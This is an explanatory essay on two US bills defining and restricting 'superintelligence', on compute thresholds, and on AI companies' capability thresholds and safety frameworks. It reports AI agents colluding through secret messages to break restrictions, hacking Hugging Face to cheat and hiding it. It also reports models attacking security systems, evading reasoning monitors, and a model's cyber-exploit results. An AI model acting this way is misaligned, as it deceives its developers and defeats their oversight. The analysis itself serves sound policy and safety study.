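Two bills in the US Congress use the word "superintelligence" for something much weaker than the systems Genewein and colleagues describe. Under both, a machine could meet the part of the definition that compares it with humans by doing about as well as people. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which would create a federal testing programme. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would make building a superintelligence a crime.

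### What each bill would do

S. 2938 would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up its programme. Anyone developing a system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Developers who refused could not release the system and would pay at least $1 million a day. Government testers would try to break each model's safeguards as skilfully as a sophisticated attacker would, then report the risks they found. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would recommend to Congress a permanent system of federal oversight.

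S. 2938 treats superintelligence only as a subject for the programme to study. Officials would help Congress judge whether AI systems might become superintelligent, and if that seemed likely, they would draft options for preventing or managing it, possibly including nationalisation. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* calls this perhaps the most controversial clause, and reports that Hawley and Blumenthal consider planning for extreme cases a strength of the bill. The bill would not stop a company that cooperated with the testers from building a superintelligence.

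The Ban Act would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also ban any system that shows one of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive humans, and pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that advanced AI means systems trained using 10^25 or more operations. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

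| | S. 2938 | Ban Act |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Officials study it and draft options | Permanent ban |
| Training compute at which duties begin | More than 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Duties at that level | Take part in government testing | Stop work, then seek a charter and approval |
| Ban on single abilities | None | Six precursor traits |
| Maximum or minimum penalty | At least $1 million a day | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" for companies |
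| Duration | Seven years unless Congress renews it | Ban permanent, pause temporary |

Neither bill has become law. *S. 2938*, a page on the legislation-tracking site Legisletter, lists two cosponsors for that bill, one from each party, and no action since its referral to the Senate commerce committee on the day Hawley introduced it. The Ban Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) has not passed either chamber. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described it as unlikely to pass in the current Republican-controlled Congress. Both bills will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it passes them first. Casar is already planning a shorter successor. In November he said on a podcast that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republican votes.

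### A superintelligence that only has to match people

S. 2938 defines artificial superintelligence by three characteristics. An AI must have all of them, or be easy to modify so that it has all of them:

1. It can operate autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and in pursuit of broad objectives.
2. It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks", including decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviour.
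3. It has the potential to "independently modify or enhance its own functions" in ways that might get around human control, which would pose substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity.

Under the Ban Act, a system counts as superintelligence if it meets either of two tests. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar published with their first announcement, the first test covers systems that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". As in S. 2938, a system also qualifies if someone could easily modify it to do so. The second test covers systems with enough ability to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

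The human comparison in both bills describes what most people in the field call AGI. Google DeepMind's announcement of its safety plan defined AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, which is almost the wording of S. 2938. According to Roll Call, superintelligence generally means AI that surpasses AGI. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, reserves "superintelligence" for AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest. The Levels of AGI scale rates a general system that matches the median skilled adult at most tasks as Competent, three levels below superintelligence.

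S. 2938 adds autonomy and self-modification to the human comparison, so it requires more than many definitions of AGI do. But the third characteristic is worded so loosely that it excludes little. The AI only has to enable a device to "potentially exhibit the capacity" to change itself in ways that "could plausibly" get around oversight. An agent that can write and run code could arguably qualify by editing its own instructions or giving itself new tools. It would not have to change its own weights, the kind of self-modification that Google DeepMind postponed.

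The first characteristic excludes more. A system that surpassed every living scientist would not be a superintelligence under S. 2938 if it only answered questions and could not easily be modified to act alone, although someone might use its answers to build a weapon. Because the definition requires all three characteristics, it can exclude even the most capable systems, which the word "superintelligence" would seem to fit best.

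The Ban Act's definition of superintelligence may have narrowed between the bill's announcement and its introduction, from systems that match or exceed human performance to those that exceed it. Stan describes the introduced version as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Roll Call and Cappelletti also write of exceeding human cognition, and none of the three mentions matching it. These are paraphrases, so they are weak evidence that the wording changed. If it did, a system that only equals people would fall outside the newer definition, which would matter in a prosecution.

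Even that wording would not raise the threshold to superintelligence in the usual sense, because it doesn't specify how much better than people a system must be, or which people. A system slightly better than the average adult at 51 of 100 tasks exceeds human performance in most of them. "Most" does at least set a minimum share, whereas "a broad range" could mean 20 of 100 tasks if they were varied enough.

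### The second route names a harm

The second route covers any system that could bring about a particular outcome, the disempowerment of humanity, without comparing AI with people. No single human can disempower humanity, so a system doesn't qualify by matching even a very able person. In principle, this route could cover a system with large gaps in its abilities, if those gaps didn't prevent it from taking power. It could also exclude an AGI that had no realistic means of taking power.

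This criterion fits the purpose of a law meant to keep humans in control more directly than a comparison of test scores does, but it is hard to apply. Evaluators can't let a model try to overthrow a government the way they can let it try a mathematics problem. They would have to test parts of the ability, such as breaking into networks or persuading people, and then argue about whether those parts together would be enough. Much would also depend on conditions outside the model, since the same system might be able to seize control of a country with badly protected computers but fail in one with good security.

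The route also covers only systems that can both plan the disempowerment and execute it, so a model that wrote an effective plan for human conspirators to carry out might fall outside it. However, the September summary counts "undermining" the US government as a form of disempowerment, which might include a system that spread false stories about an election. That would be harmful, but it is a long way from the end of human control.

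According to journalists' accounts, the introduced bill covers the "destruction" of humanity as well as its disempowerment, so a system that could kill everyone without ever holding power would now count. A system that could kill a million people would not necessarily count, because that would neither destroy nor disempower humanity. This criterion in effect sets a severity threshold far above California's 50 deaths or serious injuries. Smaller catastrophes would be in scope only through the bill's other provisions.

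### The job of 10^26 operations

Hawley and Blumenthal avoid most of these difficulties because the duties they propose depend on training compute, not on the definition of superintelligence. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying six by the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training text. A model with a trillion parameters would therefore reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. The training would take about 29 days on 100,000 chips that each sustained 400 trillion operations a second.

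Developers have to budget for a run of that size, so they know before they start whether the duties will apply. Nobody needs to decide which humans the model should match. This makes the threshold far more precise than the definition of superintelligence, and easier to apply. It also works roughly as Koessler and colleagues recommend, as a first filter that selects models for closer testing.

The compute threshold is a crude proxy for danger. It would cover a huge model trained only to forecast the weather. It would miss a smaller model with a dangerous speciality, and might miss one that had learned from a larger model's outputs using little compute. The threshold also becomes a worse proxy over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a developer could reach that ability with less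 than a hundredth of the original amount by the end of the seven-year programme.

To fix this, the bill lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of an advanced system, which takes effect only after a joint resolution approving it becomes law. This gives Congress control over who must comply, but makes the definition slow to change.

The programme in S. 2938 would test for a wide range of harms, but only in the largest models. Testers would look for attempts to deceive operators, threats to critical infrastructure and the risk that hostile states or terrorists could turn a system into a weapon. They would also look for significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. These last harms resemble the structural risks that Google DeepMind left out of its plan. But an employer can erode civil liberties with ordinary monitoring software, which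 the programme would not test.

By contrast, S. 2938's definition of a loss-of-control scenario is too broad. It covers any system that behaves contrary to its programming, which would include a program with a common bug. This does little harm in S. 2938, where the consequence is an entry in a test report, but the same wording would be alarming in a criminal law.

The Ban Act's threshold is ten times lower, the same as the EU AI Act's. The threshold determines whose work must stop during the pause and who needs a charter afterwards, but it doesn't limit the permanent ban. A company that trained a superintelligence with 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, would still break the law.

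### Trying the definition on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra around the time Sanders and Casar first announced their bill. On the day of the bill's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra could qualify as AGI. If he was right, OpenAI was already selling a system that the Ban Act's first route, as summarised that day, would prohibit.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, had made a bolder claim earlier in 2026. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when AI would be able to start and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, and Huang answered that AGI had already been achieved. He then narrowed the claim, saying that the company need not last and that AI agents had no chance of building another Nvidia. An AI could meet this standard with one commercial success, which is much less than doing the job of a chief executive.

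Both men lead companies that gain when people believe AI is powerful, so their word alone should not count for much. They may still be correct under some published definitions. Sceptics can cite other definitions, as Toner observed, and point to abilities that models still lack, such as continual learning.

Test results don't settle the matter either. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, a system has to discover each game's rules and goal for itself. A score of 100% means that it finishes the games about as efficiently as people do. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test setup and 99.9% with extra software from OpenAI that connects the model to the games.

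The standard setup is the better guide to how general a model is, because every model gets the same treatment and nobody can build knowledge of the games into the software around it. But because a company or a criminal would use whatever software helped, a law about danger should give more weight to the adapter score, which better measures what the model can do once skilled engineers have prepared it for a task.

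Both bills suggest using the higher score, because both include systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the standard. Writing an adapter is usually much easier than training a model. But neither bill specifies how easy the modification must be, or for whom. OpenAI's engineers may easily make a modification that no one else could.

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, specifies tests for each of its ten areas, so two people who ran them should get roughly the same answer. This narrows the dispute, but people can still interpret the results differently. GPT-5, an older model, had full marks in only two areas, so it clearly failed if "most domains" means matching a well-educated adult in at least six of the ten. Someone who relied on its 57% average could have reported that it was more than halfway to AGI.

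Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a model's strength in one ability can hide a gap in another. A model that can't form lasting memories may seem to remember if its developer feeds it a very long record of past conversations, but they don't count this as a substitute for memory. S. 2938 lists learning among the relevant human abilities, so a court would have to decide whether such a workaround matches human learning or only imitates its results. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition it probably wouldn't match, though a user who needed a task done might not care about the difference.

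Consistency also complicates comparisons with human performance. Kelly and other Google researchers (2026) wrote *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy, based on questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The best five of the 18 models they tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 86% when a model had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of a question. A system that was right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get five answers in a row right about 86% of the time.

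The failures were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks measure the most a model can do and obscure the least it can be relied on to do. Neither bill specifies which of these it means, though S. 2938 refers to what an AI "can enable", which suggests the most it can do. That seems right for some hazards, because an attacker who can try a hundred times needs only one success. But a system running a company or a power grid for months has to avoid serious errors throughout, so what it can do reliably matters more.

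Whether Astra falls within the human comparison therefore depends on the three choices behind "human-level". Astra is probably in scope if it is compared with an average adult on a broad range of computer tasks, using its best setup and its best attempt. It is probably out of scope if it must consistently match leading experts in every field, on tasks that include continual learning. The September summary is closer to the first reading on nearly every point, since it includes systems that match people on a broad range of tasks, not necessarily all, after easy modification.

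This uncertainty matters less under S. 2938, where Astra's status would change only what officials wrote in their reports, than under the Ban Act, where it could decide whether people went to prison. American courts may strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, and they tend to resolve real doubts about its meaning in the defendant's favour. An imprecise definition could therefore frighten developers whose systems fall far short of superintelligence and still let the first company that builds one avoid conviction.

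### A ban on single traits

The Ban Act's list of precursor traits is broader than either route to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them, including inside a company. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. Others include circumventing restrictions to hack into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

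Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, argues that the list would outlaw the leading laboratories' current models. It relies partly on the press release for the introduced bill, in which the sponsors described today's models as able to hack into computers and automate research towards smarter AI. It also cites a November 2026 assessment in which METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

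The word "automate" leaves some room for dispute, because automating a process might mean taking over all of it or only a part. If it means all, a model that writes most of a laboratory's code but depends on people to choose the experiments might be lawful. If it means a part, a simple program that tries different training settings overnight could be illegal, and researchers used such programs long before ChatGPT. Reason argues that the word is clear, though it accepts that people could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research. A press release suggests that the sponsors wanted to cover current models, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

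Other traits raise the same difficulty. The ability to deceive humans, taken literally, would include a poker program's ability to bluff. Reason adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a developer could be liable for ignoring a serious risk that a model had one of the traits. Traits this broad would make it hard for a developer to know which risks to check for.

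Still, the list means that the bill doesn't depend entirely on human-level performance, so it leaves out fewer dangerous systems than its headline definition alone would. The hypothetical system Q, which was at the 99th percentile on two tasks and poor at eight, would not match people across most domains. But if its two strengths were finding and exploiting flaws in software, the hacking trait would cover it. The weapons trait might cover a specialised biological model with no general ability.

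This creates a conflict within the bill. Sanders and Casar provide for charters and safety rules, which implies that companies could lawfully build some advanced systems after the pause. But if every capable model can deceive people or speed up AI research, few systems large enough to need a charter could be eligible for one. The new department could supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which might make some systems lawful again. Removing a single skill is sometimes practical, but removing the broad competence that meets the bill's human-performance standard would make the product worse at nearly everything its customers want.

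### The case for a low, early line

Sanders and Casar have reasons to accept a definition that is somewhat too broad. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists recent cases in which AI systems escaped human control. According to the release, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI gained access to the internet in July 2026, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for an assignment and tried to hide their cheating.

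The incident supports acting before anyone agrees that a system is superintelligent, because the agents did not need to outperform humanity to escape their test environment. It gives less support to a threshold based on human-level capabilities, because the agents were worrying for their behaviour and their number. A rule about containment, or about how quickly companies must detect and report an escape, would address the same events without comparing AI to people.

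The sponsors also say that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or delay development if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and that none has taken meaningful steps to do so. A legal threshold would replace each company's own judgement of when to do this. Casar told reporters that other industries don't get to rely on voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk.

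Timing is another reason to draw the line at human level. If systems at that level can do AI research, they could help produce much stronger systems quickly, and the growth model in Google DeepMind's plan shows how short the interval might be. A ban that started only when a machine outperformed tens of thousands of experts might come too late to enforce. A line at human level leaves a margin, and the precursor traits leave a larger one. On this view, it makes sense for the law to apply the word "superintelligence" to the last stage at which people can still prevent the much stronger systems.

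Some people who work at AI companies find this persuasive. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the bill because he thought superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, also supported it, and thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. Their support is not evidence that the bill's wording would cover the right systems.

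Others share the concern about superintelligence but object to the bill's approach. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent ban by one country, though he accepts that a temporary pause, perhaps lasting several years, may be necessary and wants a federal AI agency. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for a more measured approach. Casar acknowledged that some critics object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek an agreement, but the pause would not depend on reaching one.

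A low threshold is easier to defend for the pause than for the permanent ban. If the pause covers harmless systems, the new department can allow them once its rules are ready, so their benefits are only delayed. A permanent ban on all systems that match people across a broad range of tasks would give up their benefits even if researchers later learned to control them. Casar has spoken hopefully of medical breakthroughs from AI. Specialised systems might produce many of these, but the ban would rule out a general system that matched people at medical research and many other tasks.

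### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft had already tried to tie large obligations to the arrival of AGI, and doing so caused them a lot of trouble even though both had agreed to it. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to use its technology, but only technology developed before AGI. OpenAI's board was to determine when the company had reached AGI, which OpenAI's charter defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

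This gave one party control of a judgement worth billions of dollars to the other. In December 2024, The Information, a technology news site, reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial definition of AGI, as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. Profit is easier to check than a comparison with human workers, but it doesn't measure capability. A very capable system given away free might never meet the definition, and a narrow system that dominated a large market could.

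In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the arrangement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run until 2032 and include models developed after AGI, so a declaration would no longer end them. But OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft only until the panel confirmed AGI. The change meant that a company with a stake in the outcome would no longer be the judge, but it didn't specify which people and tasks the panel should use to decide.

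The companies removed that trigger too in April 2026. Under the revised terms, OpenAI's payments run until 2030 regardless of its technological progress, up to a total cap, and Microsoft keeps a licence until 2032 that is no longer exclusive. By the time Brockman suggested in September that Astra could qualify as AGI, those payments no longer depended on whether it did. Two companies with expert lawyers and a shared interest in a workable contract had replaced the AGI test with dates and a payment cap. Congress could similarly give a pause a fixed length or a compute limit, but a permanent ban on superintelligence would still need to define what it forbids.

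## AI companies' thresholds for single dangerous skills

The Ban Act's list of precursor traits resembles the safety policies that AI companies have published since 2023. In these policies, a company picks the few skills it considers most dangerous and sets a separate capability threshold for each, rather than a single threshold at general human-level ability. A model that reaches the biology threshold needs biological safeguards, even if it does badly at everything else.

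Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been at version 3.4 since July, and a page Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December still lists it as current. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, but OpenAI used it to classify GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. Other developers have similar documents, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on these policies.

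Google DeepMind gives the plainest description of how companies set these thresholds. Its staff start from a foreseeable path to severe harm and work backwards to the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow it. They then test each new model to see how close it is to having those capabilities, and set an alert level that it should reach before it has them. The method therefore starts from a particular disaster and uses human ability only to describe how much of a skill is too much.

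### Why a few skills might be enough

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside made the case for this approach in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They argue that a catastrophe requires only the abilities used to cause it, in response to people who would put off addressing AI risk until machines can do everything a human can. An AI that can break into computer systems or create a biological weapon is a serious threat even if it can't iron a shirt. They add that AI has not mastered tasks in the order people would expect, since models were writing code and designing drugs while robots still struggled with simple physical chores. Dangerous skills may therefore arrive before harmless ones, and safeguards introduced only after AI has every human ability would come too late.

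The claim about order has held up well. Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software, but with the standard setup it still did much worse than people on the games in ARC-AGI-3.

The number of skills a model needs to be dangerous depends on whether a person is using it to cause harm. In a case of misuse, the person supplies whatever the model lacks. A terrorist group can buy equipment, rent a room and keep a secret, so the model only has to provide the missing expertise. A misaligned system acting against everyone's wishes would need to plan, hide and recover from mistakes by itself. Morris and colleagues' suggestion that systems with very uneven skills may be easier to contain therefore applies to misaligned systems and hardly at all to misuse. In its framework, OpenAI treats hacking skill as dangerous in human hands, but also warns that a model could defeat the company's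 monitoring if it combined that skill with the ability to work alone for long periods.

### What the thresholds require

OpenAI has two levels for each skill. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development too. The table covers the three skills for which OpenAI sets thresholds, and includes the other two companies' thresholds for those skills where they exist. It also shows whether each company defines its threshold by comparing the model with people, by the harm the model makes possible, or in some other way.

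| Skill | Company | A model reaches the threshold if it can... | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Anthropic | significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon of catastrophic potential | Novices, and harm |
| Known biological or chemical weapons | OpenAI, High | give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Novices |
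| Biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons | Google DeepMind | help groups with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Harm |
| New biological or chemical weapons | Anthropic | replace a world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Top experts, and harm |
| New biological or chemical weapons | OpenAI, Critical | enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a new or regulated biological agent without human intervention | Experts, or no people at all |
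| Cyberattack | OpenAI, High | automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | The task |
| Cyberattack | OpenAI, Critical | find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal | The task |
| Cyberattack | Google DeepMind | help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Harm |
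| AI research | Anthropic | replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or plausibly account for a doubling in the pace of AI progress | Its own staff, or pace |
| AI research | OpenAI, High | help as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Mid-career engineers |
| AI research | OpenAI, Critical | outperform human research scientists, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Scientists, or pace |
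| AI research | Google DeepMind | speed up AI progress well beyond historical rates (one level), or do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost (a higher level) | Pace, or its own teams |

Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. It says it wants to keep its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that it deals with other concerns through its usage rules and research on social effects.

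Most rows still compare the system with people, but not in the way the percentiles in the Levels of AGI scale do. A percentile ranks a system among people, whereas a novice-help threshold measures how much the system adds to what a person could have done anyway. OpenAI therefore compares the model's help with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline matters because a company that compared each model only with the previous one could add a little help every time and never reach its own threshold.

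Anthropic describes the people in its threshold for new weapons in unusual detail. They are a well-funded team, with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and specialists the team can't easily hire, who number in the hundreds worldwide. The weapons could do damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model could meet this threshold and be useless at law, music and household chores, so the threshold is human-level for only one skill.

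Google DeepMind's harm thresholds are closer to what people care about, but they are harder to apply because someone has to estimate how many more attacks would succeed and how bad they would be. Google DeepMind accepts that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Koessler and colleagues described this trade-off between measuring risk and measuring capability, and the companies have resolved it differently for the same hazard.

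### Measuring research by its pace

For AI research, the companies compare models with their own employees and include cost in the definition. Anthropic counts a replacement as competitive if it costs at most five times as much as the staff. A model that could do all the work at 50 times the cost would not qualify, even though a government might be willing to pay that much.

Each company also has a threshold for pace, and these are further apart than they look. Anthropic gives an example in which developers use 3 times as much computing power each year and get 3 times as much out of it, so the effective scale of training grows 9-fold. Progress compounds, so twice the pace means two such years in one:

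9 × 9 = 81-fold growth in a year, not 18-fold.

OpenAI's Critical level requires a generation's improvement in a fifth of the usual time, sustained for several months. At the same illustrative starting rate, a full year at five times the pace would give 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold growth. The two companies use different baselines, so this comparison is rough, but OpenAI's threshold for pace is clearly much higher.

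Anthropic has found its threshold hard to define and revised it in April and July 2026. The July revision addressed a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research but something else slows it down, so the overall pace of progress stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the trend might continue. That makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway self-improvement, but it means the threshold no longer depends only on what the models can do, since a shortage of chips could keep a company below it.

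In November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which the company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A document dated the day before had concluded, with some uncertainty, that the company's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the document assessed a single model and the announcement was about where the company's research is heading. The threshold was originally a comparison between a model and a research team, but it had become a forecast. A forecast gives an earlier warning than waiting for a model to meet the threshold, but it would be much harder for an outsider to check.

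### From a biology test to new safeguards

In 2025, biology became the first of these skills to lead to major new safeguards. The most quoted evidence came from *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), in which Götting and colleagues set 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, including faults in experimental protocols. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts.

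OpenAI still judged o3 to be below its High threshold for biology when it released the model that April. That judgment is consistent with the test result, because the threshold concerns help to novices and the test involved no novices. A novice may not know which question to ask, or may understand a correct answer but still contaminate the sample.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested more directly how much the model could help novices. Participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders scored the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25%, while people who also had the model averaged 63%. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold, so it turned on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards as a precaution. These include classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers.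 They also include rewards for outsiders who find ways around the blocks, and tighter security for the model's weights.

OpenAI followed a similar course. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company set out stronger safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the High level for biology. In July, as a precaution, it treated its new product ChatGPT agent as having reached that level.

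Someone with a good written plan for a weapon still has to carry it out in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus. The core sequence was completed by 5.2% of those who could use language models and 6.6% of those with only the internet, not a meaningful difference. When the researchers pooled the separate tasks, they estimated that the models raised success about 1.4-fold, but the uncertainty was wide enough that there may have been no benefit.

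This suggests that the written trial overstated the practical help from models of that period. The models may still have helped, because so few people in either group finished that the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Models have also improved a great deal since. Even so, the safeguards were a reasonable response to a risk that nobody could rule out at the time, since the laboratory trial took months and a company has only weeks to decide whether to release a model.

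Anthropic has since changed what its thresholds commit it to. Earlier versions of the policy required it to pause if it could not put specified protections in place. Since February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans, which still include the ASL-3 protections, from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company also measures its safeguards against human performance. It set out to build an automated system that could find ways past its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it reached this goal in October.

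### From a cyber threshold to a delayed release

OpenAI did not need a human baseline to make its 2026 decision about Astra. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model on 3 September.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks for known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, testers built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public only that summer. The flaws were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra did far better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws in the process. Experts then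 had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's protective barrier and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

A working cyberattack shows that a model has the skill, so testers don't need to know what percentage of hackers could do the same. Testers can let a model attack software inside an isolated computer, but they can't let novices build a real biological weapon. This largely explains why biology thresholds depend on comparisons with people and OpenAI's cyber thresholds don't.

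The published evidence is narrower than the threshold, which refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI reached its verdict by judgement, and in this case it favoured caution.

Because of the rating, OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers. It also trained Astra to resist people trying to trick it into helping with attacks, and Astra refused 91.5% of such requests in tests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI added automatic monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions as well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that monitoring during research uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

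There are two reasons to doubt that the threshold held firmly. The framework tells OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI continued some work under stricter controls. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Instead, it announced in August that it would extend the framework, and released Astra under the existing one less than four weeks after the first warning. That may have been enough time, but OpenAI decided both what the standard was and whether it had met it.

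The other reason is that monitoring, one of the safeguards that justified the release, has become less dependable as the models have improved. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was more inclined to misbehave in ordinary use, and on most measures it was less inclined.

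The episode also shows that a more skilled model can behave better than a less skilled one. Some of the pauses in training followed the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Astra had no part in it, and no model had a Critical rating at that point. In a later test modelled on the incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs when OpenAI removed its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra was the more skilled of the two, so a threshold for hacking skill alone would have ranked them in the wrong order for this danger.

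### Skills that are not on the list

A list protects only against what is on it. OpenAI gives a skill a threshold only if the risk meets five conditions:

- There is a plausible path from the skill to severe harm.
- Testers can measure the skill.
- The harm could be large enough to meet OpenAI's severity threshold.
- The harm is new, in the sense that nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
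- The harm is immediate, or nobody could repair it.

The blogger thezvi objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that this restricts the framework to specific, named dangers. The condition about measurement is the hardest to defend as a guide to risk, because a danger doesn't shrink when nobody knows how to test for it, but it has a practical basis, since a threshold without a test would never trigger any action. OpenAI compromises by keeping a second list of skills to research, which includes a model's ability to deliberately underperform on tests, survive and copy itself without help, and undermine safeguards.

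Nuclear weapons are on that second list. OpenAI put them there because much of the necessary knowledge is secret, so the company can't study the risk fully, and because a builder would also need fissile material and special equipment. Persuasion is on neither list. OpenAI thinks many of persuasion's dangers need society-wide solutions and don't fit its definition of severe harm, so it relies on usage rules and investigations instead. Google DeepMind does have a manipulation threshold, which it calls exploratory, for models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The two companies therefore differ on whether this skill is in scope, even if their models are the same.

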